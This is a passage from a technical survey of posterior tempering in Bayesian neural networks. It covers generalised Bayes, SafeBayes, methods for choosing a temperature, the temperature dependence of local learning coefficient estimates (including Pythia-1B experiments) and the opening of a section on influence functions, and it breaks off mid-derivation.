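Bissiri and colleagues justify the Kullback–Leibler divergence by requiring coherence, which means that two batches of data must lead to the same posterior whether they arrive together or one after the other. Every fixed $\beta$ meets this requirement, so coherence does not determine $\beta$. The rule $T = \log n$ violates it because the temperature depends on the batch size. For example, 50,000 examples used all at once have an effective number of about 4,600, but two batches of 25,000, each with its own temperature,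 add up to about 4,900. The rule is therefore not a consistent way to update beliefs, though a posterior at $T = \log n$ may still be a good tool for measuring a network.

When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, Bissiri and colleagues treat a weight of one as the natural choice. For other losses the scale is arbitrary, and they offer several ways to set it without recommending a particular one. Suppose the loss for an unknown mean $\mu$ is the squared error $(\mu - y)^2$. One of their rules sets the weight so that, before any data arrive, the data and the prior are expected to contribute equal loss. With a Gaussian prior, this gives a weight of $1/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, which is the weight of a squared error in a Gaussian likelihood. For squared error, then, choosing the weight $\beta$ amounts to assuming a noise level.

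*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* concludes that tempering is consistent with Bayesian principles, since every tempered posterior is a generalised posterior. For a cold posterior, this requires adopting the tighter prior $p(w)^{1/T}$ from the start. This answers the objection that tempering is illegitimate, but the same reasoning applies equally to $T = 0.0001$ and $T = 10{,}000$, so it cannot explain why networks predict better with cold posteriors.

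### A regression that needs warming

Cold posteriors help networks that underfit. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017) gives an example in which ordinary Bayes overfits and a warmer posterior corrects the overfitting.

A fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On heads, $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and $y$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. On tails, $x$ and $y$ are both exactly zero. The model consists of polynomials of degree up to 50. It contains the correct curve, the flat line $y = 0$, and the prior gives that line substantial probability. The model's only error is the assumption that the noise variance is the same at every $x$.

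In the experiments, ordinary Bayes still predicted a wiggly curve with a large squared error at 100 data points, and the posterior moved to more complex polynomials as the data grew. A temperature of about 2.5 ($\beta \approx 0.4$) gave good predictions. Ordinary Bayes also predicted well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, so the poor predictions came from those points, even though they lay exactly on the correct curve.

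Those points distort the posterior because averaging the predictions of bad curves can give a lower log loss than the best single curve. The polynomials are close together near zero, where half the data lie, and spread apart elsewhere, so their averaged prediction has low variance at zero and higher variance elsewhere. This mimics the changing noise, which no single curve in the model can express. For $\sigma^2 = 1$, the best single curve has variance 0.5 everywhere and an expected loss of 1.07. A prediction centred on zero with variance 0.1 at $x = 0$ and variance 1 elsewhere has an expected loss of 0.59. Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for an averaged prediction that encodes the data more compactly than the best member of the model could.

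They also show when warming works. Let $w^*$ be the best setting in the model. If

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, w)}{p(y \mid x, w^*)}\right)^{\beta}\right] \leq 1 \quad \text{for every } w,$$

the likelihood-tempered posterior is the same as an ordinary posterior in another model that does contain the truth. The usual theorems then apply, and the posterior concentrates on $w^*$ as data accumulate. A correct model satisfies the condition at $\beta = 1$, but a misspecified one may need a smaller $\beta$.

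The threshold is easy to find here if we fix the noise variance at $\sigma^2/2$, its best single value. Take a curve $f$ that passes through the origin and compare it with the flat line. The points at zero contribute a ratio of exactly one. At a noisy point, the expectation is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\beta(2\beta - 1)\,f(x)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is at most one when $\beta \leq 1/2$. The posterior therefore needs a temperature of at least 2, close to the 2.5 in the experiment. At $T = 2$ the assumed noise variance doubles to $\sigma^2$, the correct value for the noisy points. The full model also learns the variance, so its threshold need not be the same.

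The image classifiers have the opposite noise error. Their softmax likelihood allows for too much label noise, so the posterior needs cooling, whereas a regression that assumes too little noise where its curves are uncertain needs warming. Knowing that a model is misspecified is therefore not enough to tell whether its posterior needs cooling or warming.

The measure of success also differs. The cold posterior effect concerns the accuracy and log loss of the averaged prediction. In the regression, the average already has a good log loss at $T = 1$, and raising the temperature fixes the squared error and the individual curves. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* notes that concentrating on the best single parameter setting can worsen the log loss, because the average may be closer to the truth than any member of the model. It also notes that deep learning researchers mostly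 use large, nearly noiseless datasets and judge predictions, while users of generalised Bayes tend to have smaller, noisier datasets and want robust or calibrated inferences.

The regression result is experimental. Grünwald and van Ommen tested finite models, so they did not prove that the error persists with unlimited data. With a single finite model, ordinary Bayes eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) extended the theory to generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, and found large improvements on simulated and real data. But Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that warming cannot handle some kinds of misspecification.

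### The SafeBayes rule

Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\beta$ with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate value, it goes through the data in order, samples weights from the posterior given the first $i - 1$ examples, and scores their predictions of example $i$. The chosen $\beta$ minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\langle -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) \big\rangle_{\beta,\, i-1}.$$

The usual criterion averages the predicted probabilities before taking the logarithm, $-\log \langle p(y_i \mid x_i, w) \rangle_{\beta,\, i-1}$. Suppose one sampled classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, but the average of the two losses is 1.20. SafeBayes uses the average of the losses, so a posterior scores well only if its individual members predict well. In the regression, the usual criterion selected values of $\beta$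 near one because the averaged prediction scored well even though the curves were bad.

SafeBayes has two drawbacks for neural networks. It requires a new posterior after every example, so 50,000 images require 50,000 posteriors for each candidate $\beta$. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, consider this infeasible even with hundreds or thousands of data points if each posterior takes hours to sample. SafeBayes also searches only between $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, so it cannot select a cold posterior.

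### When temperature hardly affects predictions

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that in moderate to large samples the temperature of a likelihood-tempered posterior has almost no effect on predictions. As the sample size $n$ grows, the prediction averaged over the posterior becomes indistinguishable from that of the single parameter setting that fits the data best, for all $\beta$ in any fixed range that excludes zero and infinity. The result holds even if the model is wrong. It also covers temperatures that rise with $n$, provided that $n\beta$ still grows without limit, as it does for $T = \log n$.

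In 1,000 simulated datasets from a Gaussian with an unknown mean, with $\beta$ varied from 0.01 to 100, the distance between the predicted and true distributions barely changed once $\beta$ exceeded a threshold. That threshold seemed to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In small samples, the temperature can matter a great deal. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has a 1% chance of showing five tails in a row. In the limit $T \to 0$, the predicted probability of heads would then be zero, which any positive temperature avoids.

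The proof assumes that nearly all of the posterior's probability already lies in a small region around one best setting. Changing the temperature then only widens or narrows a distribution whose width is too small to affect predictions. In a small fixed model, enough data will tightly constrain every direction in weight space. But a network with more weights than examples has directions that the data constrain weakly or not at all. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data add a precision of only 1 along some direction. The variance is 0.5 at $T = 1$ and 0.09 at $T = 0.1$, so the temperature still changes any prediction that depends on that direction.

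McLatchie and colleagues suggest that the cold posterior effect is an instance of the phenomenon their theorem describes, in which predictions stop changing with temperature, although they say that Bayesian neural networks never satisfy their assumptions. Their suggestion is hard to accept because cooling clearly changed the predictions of networks trained on augmented CIFAR-10 images.

An older result by Watanabe, used in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, points to the same distinction. For a correct model with $d$ weights that the data can identify, the average test loss exceeds its minimum by about $d/(2n)$ at every temperature, but for neural networks the corresponding term varies with temperature in a way nobody has worked out in general.

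### Ways of choosing a temperature

The simplest way to choose a temperature is to sample the posterior at several temperatures and keep the temperature with the lowest loss on held-out data. This optimises the averaged prediction directly, but each temperature requires its own sampling run.

*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* replaces the search over temperatures with a single training run. It fits the weights and $\beta$ together by maximising the normalised tempered likelihood $q_\beta$ of the training labels, and stops when the likelihood on a validation set no longer improves. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this run took 35 minutes, and sampling the posterior at the chosen temperature took another 327. Sampling at ten temperatures would have taken 3,270 minutes.

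| CIFAR-10 accuracy | $T = 1$ | Fitted temperature | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 88.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Without augmentation | 89.1% | 89.9% | 89.9% |

In both cases, the fitted temperature did as well as the one found by search. Cooling gave a small gain without augmentation, whereas Izmailov and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy.

In regression, the likelihood is highest when $\sigma^2/\beta = r$, where $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise variance and $r$ is the fitted network's average squared error. With an assumed variance of 1 and an average squared error of 0.01, this gives $\beta = 100$. Fitting $\beta$ therefore estimates how noisy the labels are, not how uncertain the weights should be. If a network fits its training data perfectly, a $\beta$ fitted on that data would go to infinity, which is why the validation set matters.

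For a softmax classifier, the likelihood alone may not determine $\beta$. If training can rescale the last layer freely, doubling that layer's weights and biases changes $q_\beta$ in the same way as doubling $\beta$. The value of $\beta$ then depends on the optimiser, and the paper lists poorly tuned optimisation as a risk. The paper's theoretical support covers only linear regression with Gaussian noise.

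*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) compared several methods for choosing the temperature on simulated linear regressions with up to 5,000 data points. In the misspecified version, the model omitted one of the three input variables.

| Method | What it optimises | Selected $\beta$ as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian cross-validation | Log loss of the averaged prediction for each left-out example | Shrinks like $1/n$ if a variable is missing; otherwise effectively infinite in about half the datasets and shrinking in the rest |
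| Leave-one-out squared error | Squared error of the posterior mean's prediction | Approaches a constant |
| Train-test split | Squared error of the posterior mean on a held-out 30% | Effectively infinite in about half the datasets and shrinking in the rest |
| SafeBayes | Average loss of individual sampled settings | Approaches a constant |

The $1/n$ result shows how a temperature can compensate for a fault that has nothing to do with the weights. Omitting the variable raises the true noise variance from 1 to 2, but the model still assumes 1. The posterior can add the missing variance to the predictions only through uncertainty about the weights. That uncertainty persists as data accumulate only if $n\beta$ stays roughly constant, so $\beta$ must shrink like $1/n$. The predictions become less overconfident, but the posterior greatly overstates how uncertain the weights are given the data.

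The methods also gave different results on real data. On subsamples of a wage survey of 28,155 men, Bayesian cross-validation always selected an effectively infinite $\beta$, while SafeBayes nearly always selected a value close to one.

Ray and colleagues prove results about the posterior when $\beta$ is chosen using the data. If $\beta$ shrinks more slowly than $1/n$, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the best-fitting setting of the weights, with variance proportional to $1/(n\beta)$. The posterior mean is interchangeable with the best-fitting setting for large-sample inference only if $\beta$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 50{,}000$ examples, these thresholds correspond to temperatures of about 50,000 and 224, up to constant factors. The results do not show that the chosen temperature is a good one. They also assume a fixed number of weights and a unique best-fitting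 setting, so they do not carry over to large neural networks.

Zafar and Nicholls choose $\beta$ by simulating new datasets from the posterior and checking whether the real data fit the model about as well as the simulated data do. They select the lowest $\beta$ that passes this test at the 10% level. In their case study, a model of how word meanings change, the selected $\beta$ gave better predictions than ordinary Bayes, but they note that it is easy to construct examples where the method fails.

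### The range of temperatures in use

Some researchers choose a temperature for a purpose other than prediction or belief. The table compares settings for 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10. The last row comes from a different dataset, so only its effective number of examples is comparable.

| Purpose | Temperature | Effective number of examples $n\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with a very cold posterior | 0.0001 | 500,000,000 |
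| Ordinary Bayes | 1 | 50,000 |
| Complexity estimates | $\log n \approx 10.8$ | About 4,600 |
| Complexity estimates in a published transformer study (different dataset) | Not comparable | 30 |

The coldest setting is realistic, since Kapoor and colleagues found that temperatures of 0.0001 or lower gave the best predictions on CIFAR-10 with their most varied augmentation. The transformer setting comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). The temperatures in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 17 million, although both rows describe a "tempered posterior".

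Carroll and colleagues aimed for the theoretically recommended $n\beta = n/\log n$, which would be about 8 million for their 153.6 million training sequences. They raised $n\beta$ only as far as their sampler gave stable estimates and settled on 30, so their temperature was about 270,000 times higher than the recommended one.

The weight that an $n\beta$ of 30 gives the data also depends on the scale of the loss. Carroll and colleagues used squared error, not the negative log-likelihood, and their labels had a noise variance of 0.125. In a Gaussian likelihood with that variance, the loss on a label is four times its squared error, so an $n\beta$ of 30 gives the data the weight of 7.5 labels. Each training sequence contained 16 labels, so all the data in that study had less than half the weight of one sequence.

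## Complexity estimates at different temperatures

The transformer study with an effective number of 30 examples used its tempered posterior to estimate the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Researchers track $\lambda$ during training because a change in it can mark when a network learns something new. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), such measurements can be repeated automatically for every part of a network, but they cannot by themselves show which computation has changed. Every practical estimate of $\lambda$ depends on temperature, although the coefficient itself does not.

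### From low-loss volume to free energy

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the expected loss $L$ on new data. Lau and colleagues consider the volume $V(t)$ of nearby weights whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than a tolerance $t$. As $t$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(t) \approx c\, t^{\lambda}\,(-\log t)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive integer. In the simplest case $m = 1$ and the logarithm drops out. Halving the tolerance then divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ extra bits to specify weights that are good enough.

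For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region where the loss is below $t$ is a disc of area $\pi t$, so $\lambda = 1$. If there are $d$ weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, $\lambda = d/2$. A direction in which the loss rises only as $w^4$ adds $1/4$ instead of $1/2$, and a direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing. The loss $(w_1 + w_2)^2$ has two weights but $\lambda = 1/2$, because equal and opposite changes to the weights do not change the loss. $\lambda$ is roughly half the number of directions that the data constrain.

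*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives the exact value of $\lambda$ for a two-layer network whose hidden neurons square their input. A neuron with $d$ input weights and $p$ output weights normally adds $(d + p - 1)/2$ to $\lambda$. It adds this rather than $(d + p)/2$ because its weights can be rescaled without changing what it contributes to the network's output, for example by doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four. Only distinct, active neurons add to $\lambda$, so two networks of the same size and with the same training loss can have different values of $\lambda$.

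The volume law determines the free energy, $F(\beta) = -\log Z(\beta)$, where $Z$ is the normalising constant of the likelihood-tempered posterior near $w^*$. Ignoring for now the difference between training loss and expected loss, and taking $m = 1$,

$$Z(\beta) = e^{-n\beta L(w^*)} \int_0^\infty e^{-n\beta t}\, dV(t) = e^{-n\beta L(w^*)}\; c\,\Gamma(\lambda + 1)\,(n\beta)^{-\lambda},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Taking logarithms gives

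$$F(\beta) = n\beta L(w^*) + \lambda \log(n\beta) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term measures how badly the solution fits, and the second is a penalty for complexity. Bayesian predictions about which solution training finds weigh these terms against each other, but here they provide a way to measure $\lambda$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $n\beta$ is the posterior average of the loss, so

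$$\langle L \rangle_\beta = L(w^*) + \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

Sampling therefore raises the average loss above its minimum by $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying the measured rise by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$.

### Where $\beta = 1/\log n$ comes from

Watanabe wanted the free energy at $\beta = 1$, which statisticians use to compare models. Computing it directly means averaging the total loss at every inverse temperature from 0 to 1, because

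$$F(1) = \int_0^1 \langle nL_n \rangle_\beta \, d\beta.$$

Watanabe looked for a single temperature at which the average total loss equals this integral. To leading order, the free energy at $\beta = 1$ is $nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$, and the average total loss at inverse temperature $\beta$ is $nL_n(w^*) + \lambda/\beta$. These are equal when $\beta = 1/\log n$.

The rule comes from estimating the free energy, and this argument does not show that it is the best temperature for estimating $\lambda$. Chen and Murfet note that Watanabe's theorem also covers $\beta = \beta_0/\log n$ for other constants $\beta_0$, and that researchers often pick a different value because the sampler behaves better.

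The theorem does need $\beta$ to shrink as the dataset grows. The one-number model, with noise variance 1 and a flat prior, shows why. Suppose we measure the rise in training loss from the true mean, which minimises the expected loss. The estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta z^2}{2},$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable that reflects the luck of the sample. The correct answer is $1/2$. At $\beta = 1$ the estimate is zero on average, because the posterior is no wider than the random error in the data. At $\beta = 1/\log n$ with 50,000 observations, it averages 0.45. Measuring from the sample mean would give exactly $1/2$ at any temperature in this model. Practitioners do something similar when they measure from the trained weights. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that this uses the data twice but saw no harm from it in their experiments.

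### The estimator step by step

Lau and colleagues turn the theory into a procedure as follows.

1. Take the free energy $F$ of a small ball around $w^*$ at $\beta = 1$. Solving $F \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$ for the coefficient gives $\lambda \approx (F - nL_n(w^*))/\log n$.
2. Replace the ball, whose hard edge is awkward for a sampler, with the Gaussian pull of strength $\gamma$. This gives the localised posterior.
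3. Replace $F$, which nobody can compute for a large network, with the average of $nL_n$ over that posterior at $\beta = 1/\log n$.
4. Estimate that average from $S$ Langevin samples, starting at $w^*$.

The result is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L_n(w_s) - L_n(w^*)\right].$$

To save time, Lau and colleagues reuse the small-batch losses the sampler has already computed. With 50,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 4,600. If the loss is 0.10 at the trained weights and averages 0.15 over the samples, $\hat\lambda$ is about 231. A network with a million weights would have $\lambda = 500{,}000$ if the data determined every weight.

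Tests with known answers support the estimator. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) used deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without any nonlinear step. Theory gives their learning coefficient exactly, and the estimates matched it for networks of up to 100 million weights. On a small nonlinear network, Langevin sampling with small batches agreed with a slower sampler that uses all the data and corrects its own errors. In both tests the sampler started from the weights that had generated the data, so $w^*$ was a true minimum. Chen and Murfet do not expect the weights of a trained language model to be at a true minimum.

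### Adding up the directions

The derivation assumed that the power law holds at the tolerance the sampler explores and that the pull towards $w^*$ has no effect. A quadratic loss shows what happens otherwise. Along a direction of curvature $h$, the localised posterior has variance $1/(n\beta h + \gamma)$. The average rise in loss is $h/2$ times this variance, so the direction adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

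to the estimate. The contribution is close to $1/2$ if $n\beta h$ is much larger than $\gamma$ and close to zero if it is much smaller. Take $\gamma = 1$ and three directions with curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, so that $\lambda = 1.5$.

| $n\beta$ | $h = 1$ | $h = 0.01$ | $h = 0.0001$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 1.00 |
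| 100,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 1.45 |

The estimate includes about one direction at the hottest setting, two at the middle one, and nearly three at the coldest. It depends here only on the ratio of $n\beta$ to $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 100$ and $n\beta = 1{,}000$, the estimate is 0.50 again, so a stronger pull leaves out the same directions as a higher temperature.

When $n\beta h$ is far below $\gamma$ in every direction, the formula reduces to $n\beta/(2\gamma)$ times the sum of all the curvatures, so the estimate measures total curvature and grows in proportion to $n\beta$. It starts to count directions only when the posterior is clearly narrower than the pull alone would make it.

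### Which patterns in the data an estimate can register

Chen and Murfet connect this resolution to patterns in text. They arrange the probabilities of the next words, given the preceding words, in a large matrix and split it into components called modes, ordered by size. In a collection of web text, books and code, one mode links phrases such as "in order" and "in response" to the word "to". For a pair of words that occur only with each other, the mode's size is the square root of the pair's probability, so rare pairs have small modes. Removing the modes below some cutoff gives a simplified distribution that keeps the main patterns.

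Their theorem compares the estimate on the real data with the estimate on the simplified data. Let $A$ bound how much the removed modes change the gradient of the expected loss, and $B$ how much they change the loss itself. Let $M$ be the greatest curvature the sampler meets and $Q$ the greatest slope. With a constant step size, and leaving out terms that vanish with more data and larger batches, the two estimates differ with high probability by less than

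$$\frac{n\beta\, Q A}{\gamma/(n\beta) - M} + 2n\beta B.$$

The bound shrinks as $n\beta$ falls, so an estimate at a higher temperature cannot distinguish the real data from a coarser simplification. This could also explain why estimates are reasonable even when the trained weights are not at a minimum of the real loss. The weights may be close to a minimum of the loss on the patterns that the network has already learned.

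The theorem limits what a hot estimate can detect, but it does not prove that a colder one will detect more, because a looser upper bound does not guarantee a higher estimate. It also requires $n\beta M < \gamma$, so that the pull is stronger than the steepest part of the loss. In the quadratic example, the theorem therefore applies only when every direction adds less than $1/4$, half of its full value.

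For the 6.9-billion-weight language model Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet report using $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, which requires $M$ to be below 30. They found no measurements of curvature for large transformers, but cite a maximum of about 150 for a small image network. Halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$ would raise the limit to 120, which they suggest would bring the condition within the right order of magnitude.

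### Sweeping the temperature to find circuits

Chen and Murfet note that researchers had hardly studied the effect of $\beta$ on these estimates except when tuning the sampler. One proposal is to sweep the temperature to identify a spectrum of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. A circuit's efficiency is how much it lowers the loss relative to its complexity. A general rule for regular verbs is efficient because it applies to many sentences, while a memorised irregular verb helps with only a few. As the temperature rises, the sampler should disrupt the least efficient circuits first. A plot of the estimate against the logarithm of the temperature would then show flat stretches separated by jumps. A jump would mark the temperature at which a group of circuits fails, and a longer flat stretch would mean that the circuits at that level do more to reduce the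 loss.

Such a sweep can return different estimates of $\lambda$, even though $\lambda$ itself does not depend on $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ only multiplies the loss by a constant. For example, the weights at which $100L$ is within $t$ of its minimum are the same weights at which $L$ is within $t/100$ of its minimum, so their volume follows a power law in $t$ with the same exponent.

This is correct for the coefficient, which describes the limit of zero tolerance. A sampler at finite $n\beta$ explores weights whose loss is about $\lambda/(n\beta)$ above the minimum, and the volume may follow a different law at that height. Take the one-weight loss $\varepsilon w^2 + w^4$ with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and no pull. Very close to zero the quadratic term dominates, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Once $w^2$ exceeds 0.01, the fourth power dominates and the loss behaves like $w^4$, whose coefficient is $1/4$. Integrating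 over the posterior gives these estimates:

| $n\beta$ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat\lambda$ | 0.252 | 0.266 | 0.367 | 0.493 | 0.500 |

The estimate doubles even though $\lambda$ is fixed. The crossover occurs near $n\beta = 1/\varepsilon^2 = 10{,}000$, and its location shows the scale at which the loss changes shape. A temperature sweep can therefore provide information that the limiting coefficient omits.

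A sweep separates circuits only if their scales are far enough apart. In the example with three curvatures, each is a hundred times the next, yet the estimate has no flat stretch between $n\beta = 10$ and 10,000, rising by about 0.25 for every tenfold increase. With only two directions, of curvature 1 and 0.000001, the estimate would stay between 0.495 and 0.505 from $n\beta = 100$ to 10,000. Real circuits would need similarly wide gaps in scale to show up as separate steps.

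### Loss variance as specific heat

A researcher can also check at a single temperature whether the estimate is on a flat stretch. The average loss falls with $n\beta$ at a rate equal to its posterior variance. Differentiating $\hat\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log \beta} = \hat\lambda - C, \qquad C = \beta^2\, \mathrm{Var}_\beta(nL_n).$$

In physics, $C$ is the specific heat, which measures how much energy a material absorbs as it warms. Furman and Lau describe $\lambda$ as the specific heat at low temperature. If $\hat\lambda$ and $C$ agree, the estimate will not change with a small change in temperature. In the example with three curvatures at $n\beta = 1{,}000$, $\hat\lambda$ is 1.00 and $C$ is 0.92, so the estimate is still rising as $n\beta$ increases. Both come from the same samples, but the variance should be calculated from the loss on the full dataset, because random differences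 between small batches would inflate it.

*Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* uses the same variance to interpret the singular fluctuation, a quantity in Watanabe's theory that governs the gap between training loss and test loss. The paper proves that the second derivative of $-\log Z$ has the same magnitude as the variance of the total loss. It then equates this variance with the sum of the variances of the losses on each example, but the two generally differ because the losses on different examples are correlated. In the one-number model with a flat prior, the total loss has variance $1/2$, while the separate variances add up to about 1. Using the sum in the check above would give the wrong slope.

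In the paper's experiments on a mixture of two Gaussian clusters with 200 data points, the summed variance, scaled by $\beta^2/2$, and the uncertainty about how many points belonged to each cluster both fell smoothly as $\beta$ rose from 0.25 to 2. This range is too narrow to rule out abrupt changes at other temperatures.

### A temperature sweep in a billion-weight model

Ji and colleagues tested the temperature dependence in Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which move information between words, and one MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The model has 144 of these components in total. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. Ji and colleagues changed the weights of one component at a time and used the distance between the new predictions and the trained model's predictions as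 the loss, so the trained weights are an exact minimum.

The sweep covered seven components at six checkpoints between the start and end of training. It used inverse temperatures $n\beta$ from 100 to 1,000,000 and radii of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.4. The radius $r$ is the spread the pull allows, relative to the typical size of a weight, so $\gamma = 1/r^2$. At each of the 630 settings, Ji and colleagues sampled the real loss and a purely quadratic loss with the same curvature.

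At the smallest radius, the two estimates agreed within 1.2% at every temperature and checkpoint, so close to the trained weights the estimate reflected almost nothing but curvature. At a radius of 0.15, the estimates from the real loss were up to about 10% higher. At 0.4, they were 30 to 60% higher for the MLPs, but those samples were far enough from the trained weights to change the model's predictions noticeably.

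The result is less informative about temperature than the range of temperatures tested suggests. The samplers passed the convergence checks with both losses for only 405 of the 630 settings, and the failures were concentrated at inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above. Where the samplers worked well, the estimate grew in proportion to $n\beta$, as it does in the hot regime of the quadratic formula. In that regime, the posterior is hardly narrower than the pull alone would make it, and the estimate is just a rescaled sum of the curvatures. The samplers failed in the cold regime, where the estimate would count directions.

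Ji and colleagues therefore calculated the colder estimates from the curvatures, for all 144 components at 154 checkpoints. In the final model, the median estimate was 58% of what proportional growth would predict at $n\beta/\gamma = 1{,}000$, and 4% at 1,000,000. The estimate had started to reflect the number of directions, but it never levelled off, because the curvatures had no gap between large and small. Near the upper end of this range, each tenfold increase in $n\beta$ still raised it about fourfold, and beyond the range the increase was larger. This is evidence that a temperature sweep would not show clear steps, at least for a single component on this task. It also means that no setting in this range gave an estimate of the limiting coefficient.

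The usual Langevin sampler did worse. Ji and colleagues ran it with $\gamma = 100$ and $n\beta = 636$, which is $n/\log n$ for their 5,475 predictions. After 160 steps, even with the smaller of two step sizes, the weights had typically moved by three times their normal size, and no run stayed where the predictions were preserved. Raising $n\beta$ to 1,700 did not change the distance, because the injected noise determined it. Most of the estimates were negative, with medians of $-172$ and $-544$ at the two temperatures, although $\lambda$ cannot be negative. The sampler had lowered the loss by training the model further on the bracket strings. Keeping it close enough to the trained weights would require a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, and the loss would then hardly influence the samples.

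These failures don't contradict the success on deep linear networks, where the sampler started from a true minimum. They suggest that even when an estimate from a large language model is stable, researchers still need to check how far the weights moved and whether the sampled distribution changes with temperature.

### Comparisons at a fixed $n\beta$ and $\gamma$

Comparing the estimates for two checkpoints is sound if both estimates use the same data, loss, sampler, $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the sampler has converged. A higher estimate then means that the same kind of random change to the weights raises the loss more. Lau and colleagues made such comparisons for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum produced lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even when the training losses were all close to zero.

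The ranking can change with temperature. Suppose network A has two directions of curvature 1, network B has ten of curvature 0.001, and $\gamma = 1$. At $n\beta = 10$, the estimates are 0.91 for A and 0.05 for B. At $n\beta = 100{,}000$, they are 1.00 and 4.95. Under the quadratic formula, the order is the same at all temperatures if, after sorting each network's curvatures by size, every curvature of one network is at least as large as the corresponding curvature of the other. Otherwise the order may change. In Pythia-1B, doubling or halving $n\beta$ or the radius barely changed the ranking of 18 components in the final model, but these settings were all in the hot regime.

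A conclusion about what the network is doing can also depend on the temperature. Ji and colleagues had disabled parts of the model to identify 26 components that carry out the bracket task. A hot estimate measures the sum of curvatures. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in this sum had a median correlation of 0.56 with changes in how much each of these components mattered, though much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The researchers then asked what a cold estimate adds once the sum of curvatures is known. The correlation was 0.47 for the other 118 components but only 0.09 for the 26. They attribute this to established components growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain. In the quadratic formula, such a direction already contributes $1/2$, so making it steeper adds almost nothing.

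The estimate also depends on the units of the weights. The true $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, but the pull penalizes steps of equal length equally in every direction of the chosen coordinates. Weights grow during training, so a fixed $\gamma$ allows a smaller relative change at later checkpoints. Ji and colleagues measured each component's curvature over training relative to both the current and the final size of the weights, and the two histories had a median rank correlation of only 0.60. A rise in the estimate over training should therefore persist under a change of units before anyone interprets it as growth in complexity.

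Comparing different models is harder. Watanabe's rule gives an $n\beta$ about 70 times as large for five million training examples as for 50,000, so following the rule for each model breaks the condition that $n\beta$ be equal. Summing the loss over a 1,000-word text instead of averaging it has the same effect as multiplying $n\beta$ by 1,000. A larger model could also score as more complex because it has many weights that barely affect the loss. At $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, a million directions of curvature 0.000001 add 5.0 to the estimate, while ten directions of curvature 1 add 4.5. To claim that one model has the larger $\lambda$, a researcher would have to show that both estimates have levelled off as $n\beta$ increases.

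## Influence estimates at different temperatures

An influence estimate predicts how a network's behaviour would change if a single training example counted for more, whereas a complexity estimate describes the trained solution as a whole. Safety researchers use influence estimates to trace behaviour back to the training data behind it, to detect inputs that trigger hidden behaviour, and to correct biased training sets. The newer methods for estimating influence use the same localised posterior as complexity estimates, so their results also depend on the temperature.

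### Classical influence functions

Give every training example a multiplier $s_i$, normally 1, so that training minimises $\sum_i s_i \ell_i(w)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The classical influence of the example on a quantity $\varphi$, such as the loss on a test image, is the rate at which $\varphi$ changes at the trained weights $w^*$ as $s_i$ increases. At a minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero for any choice of multipliers. Differentiating that condition with respect to $s_i$ gives

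$$nH\,\frac{dw^*}{ds_i} + g_i = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss and $g_i$ is the gradient of $\ell_i$, both at $w^*$. Solving for the change in the weights and multiplying by the gradient $g_\varphi$ of $\varphi$ gives the influence:

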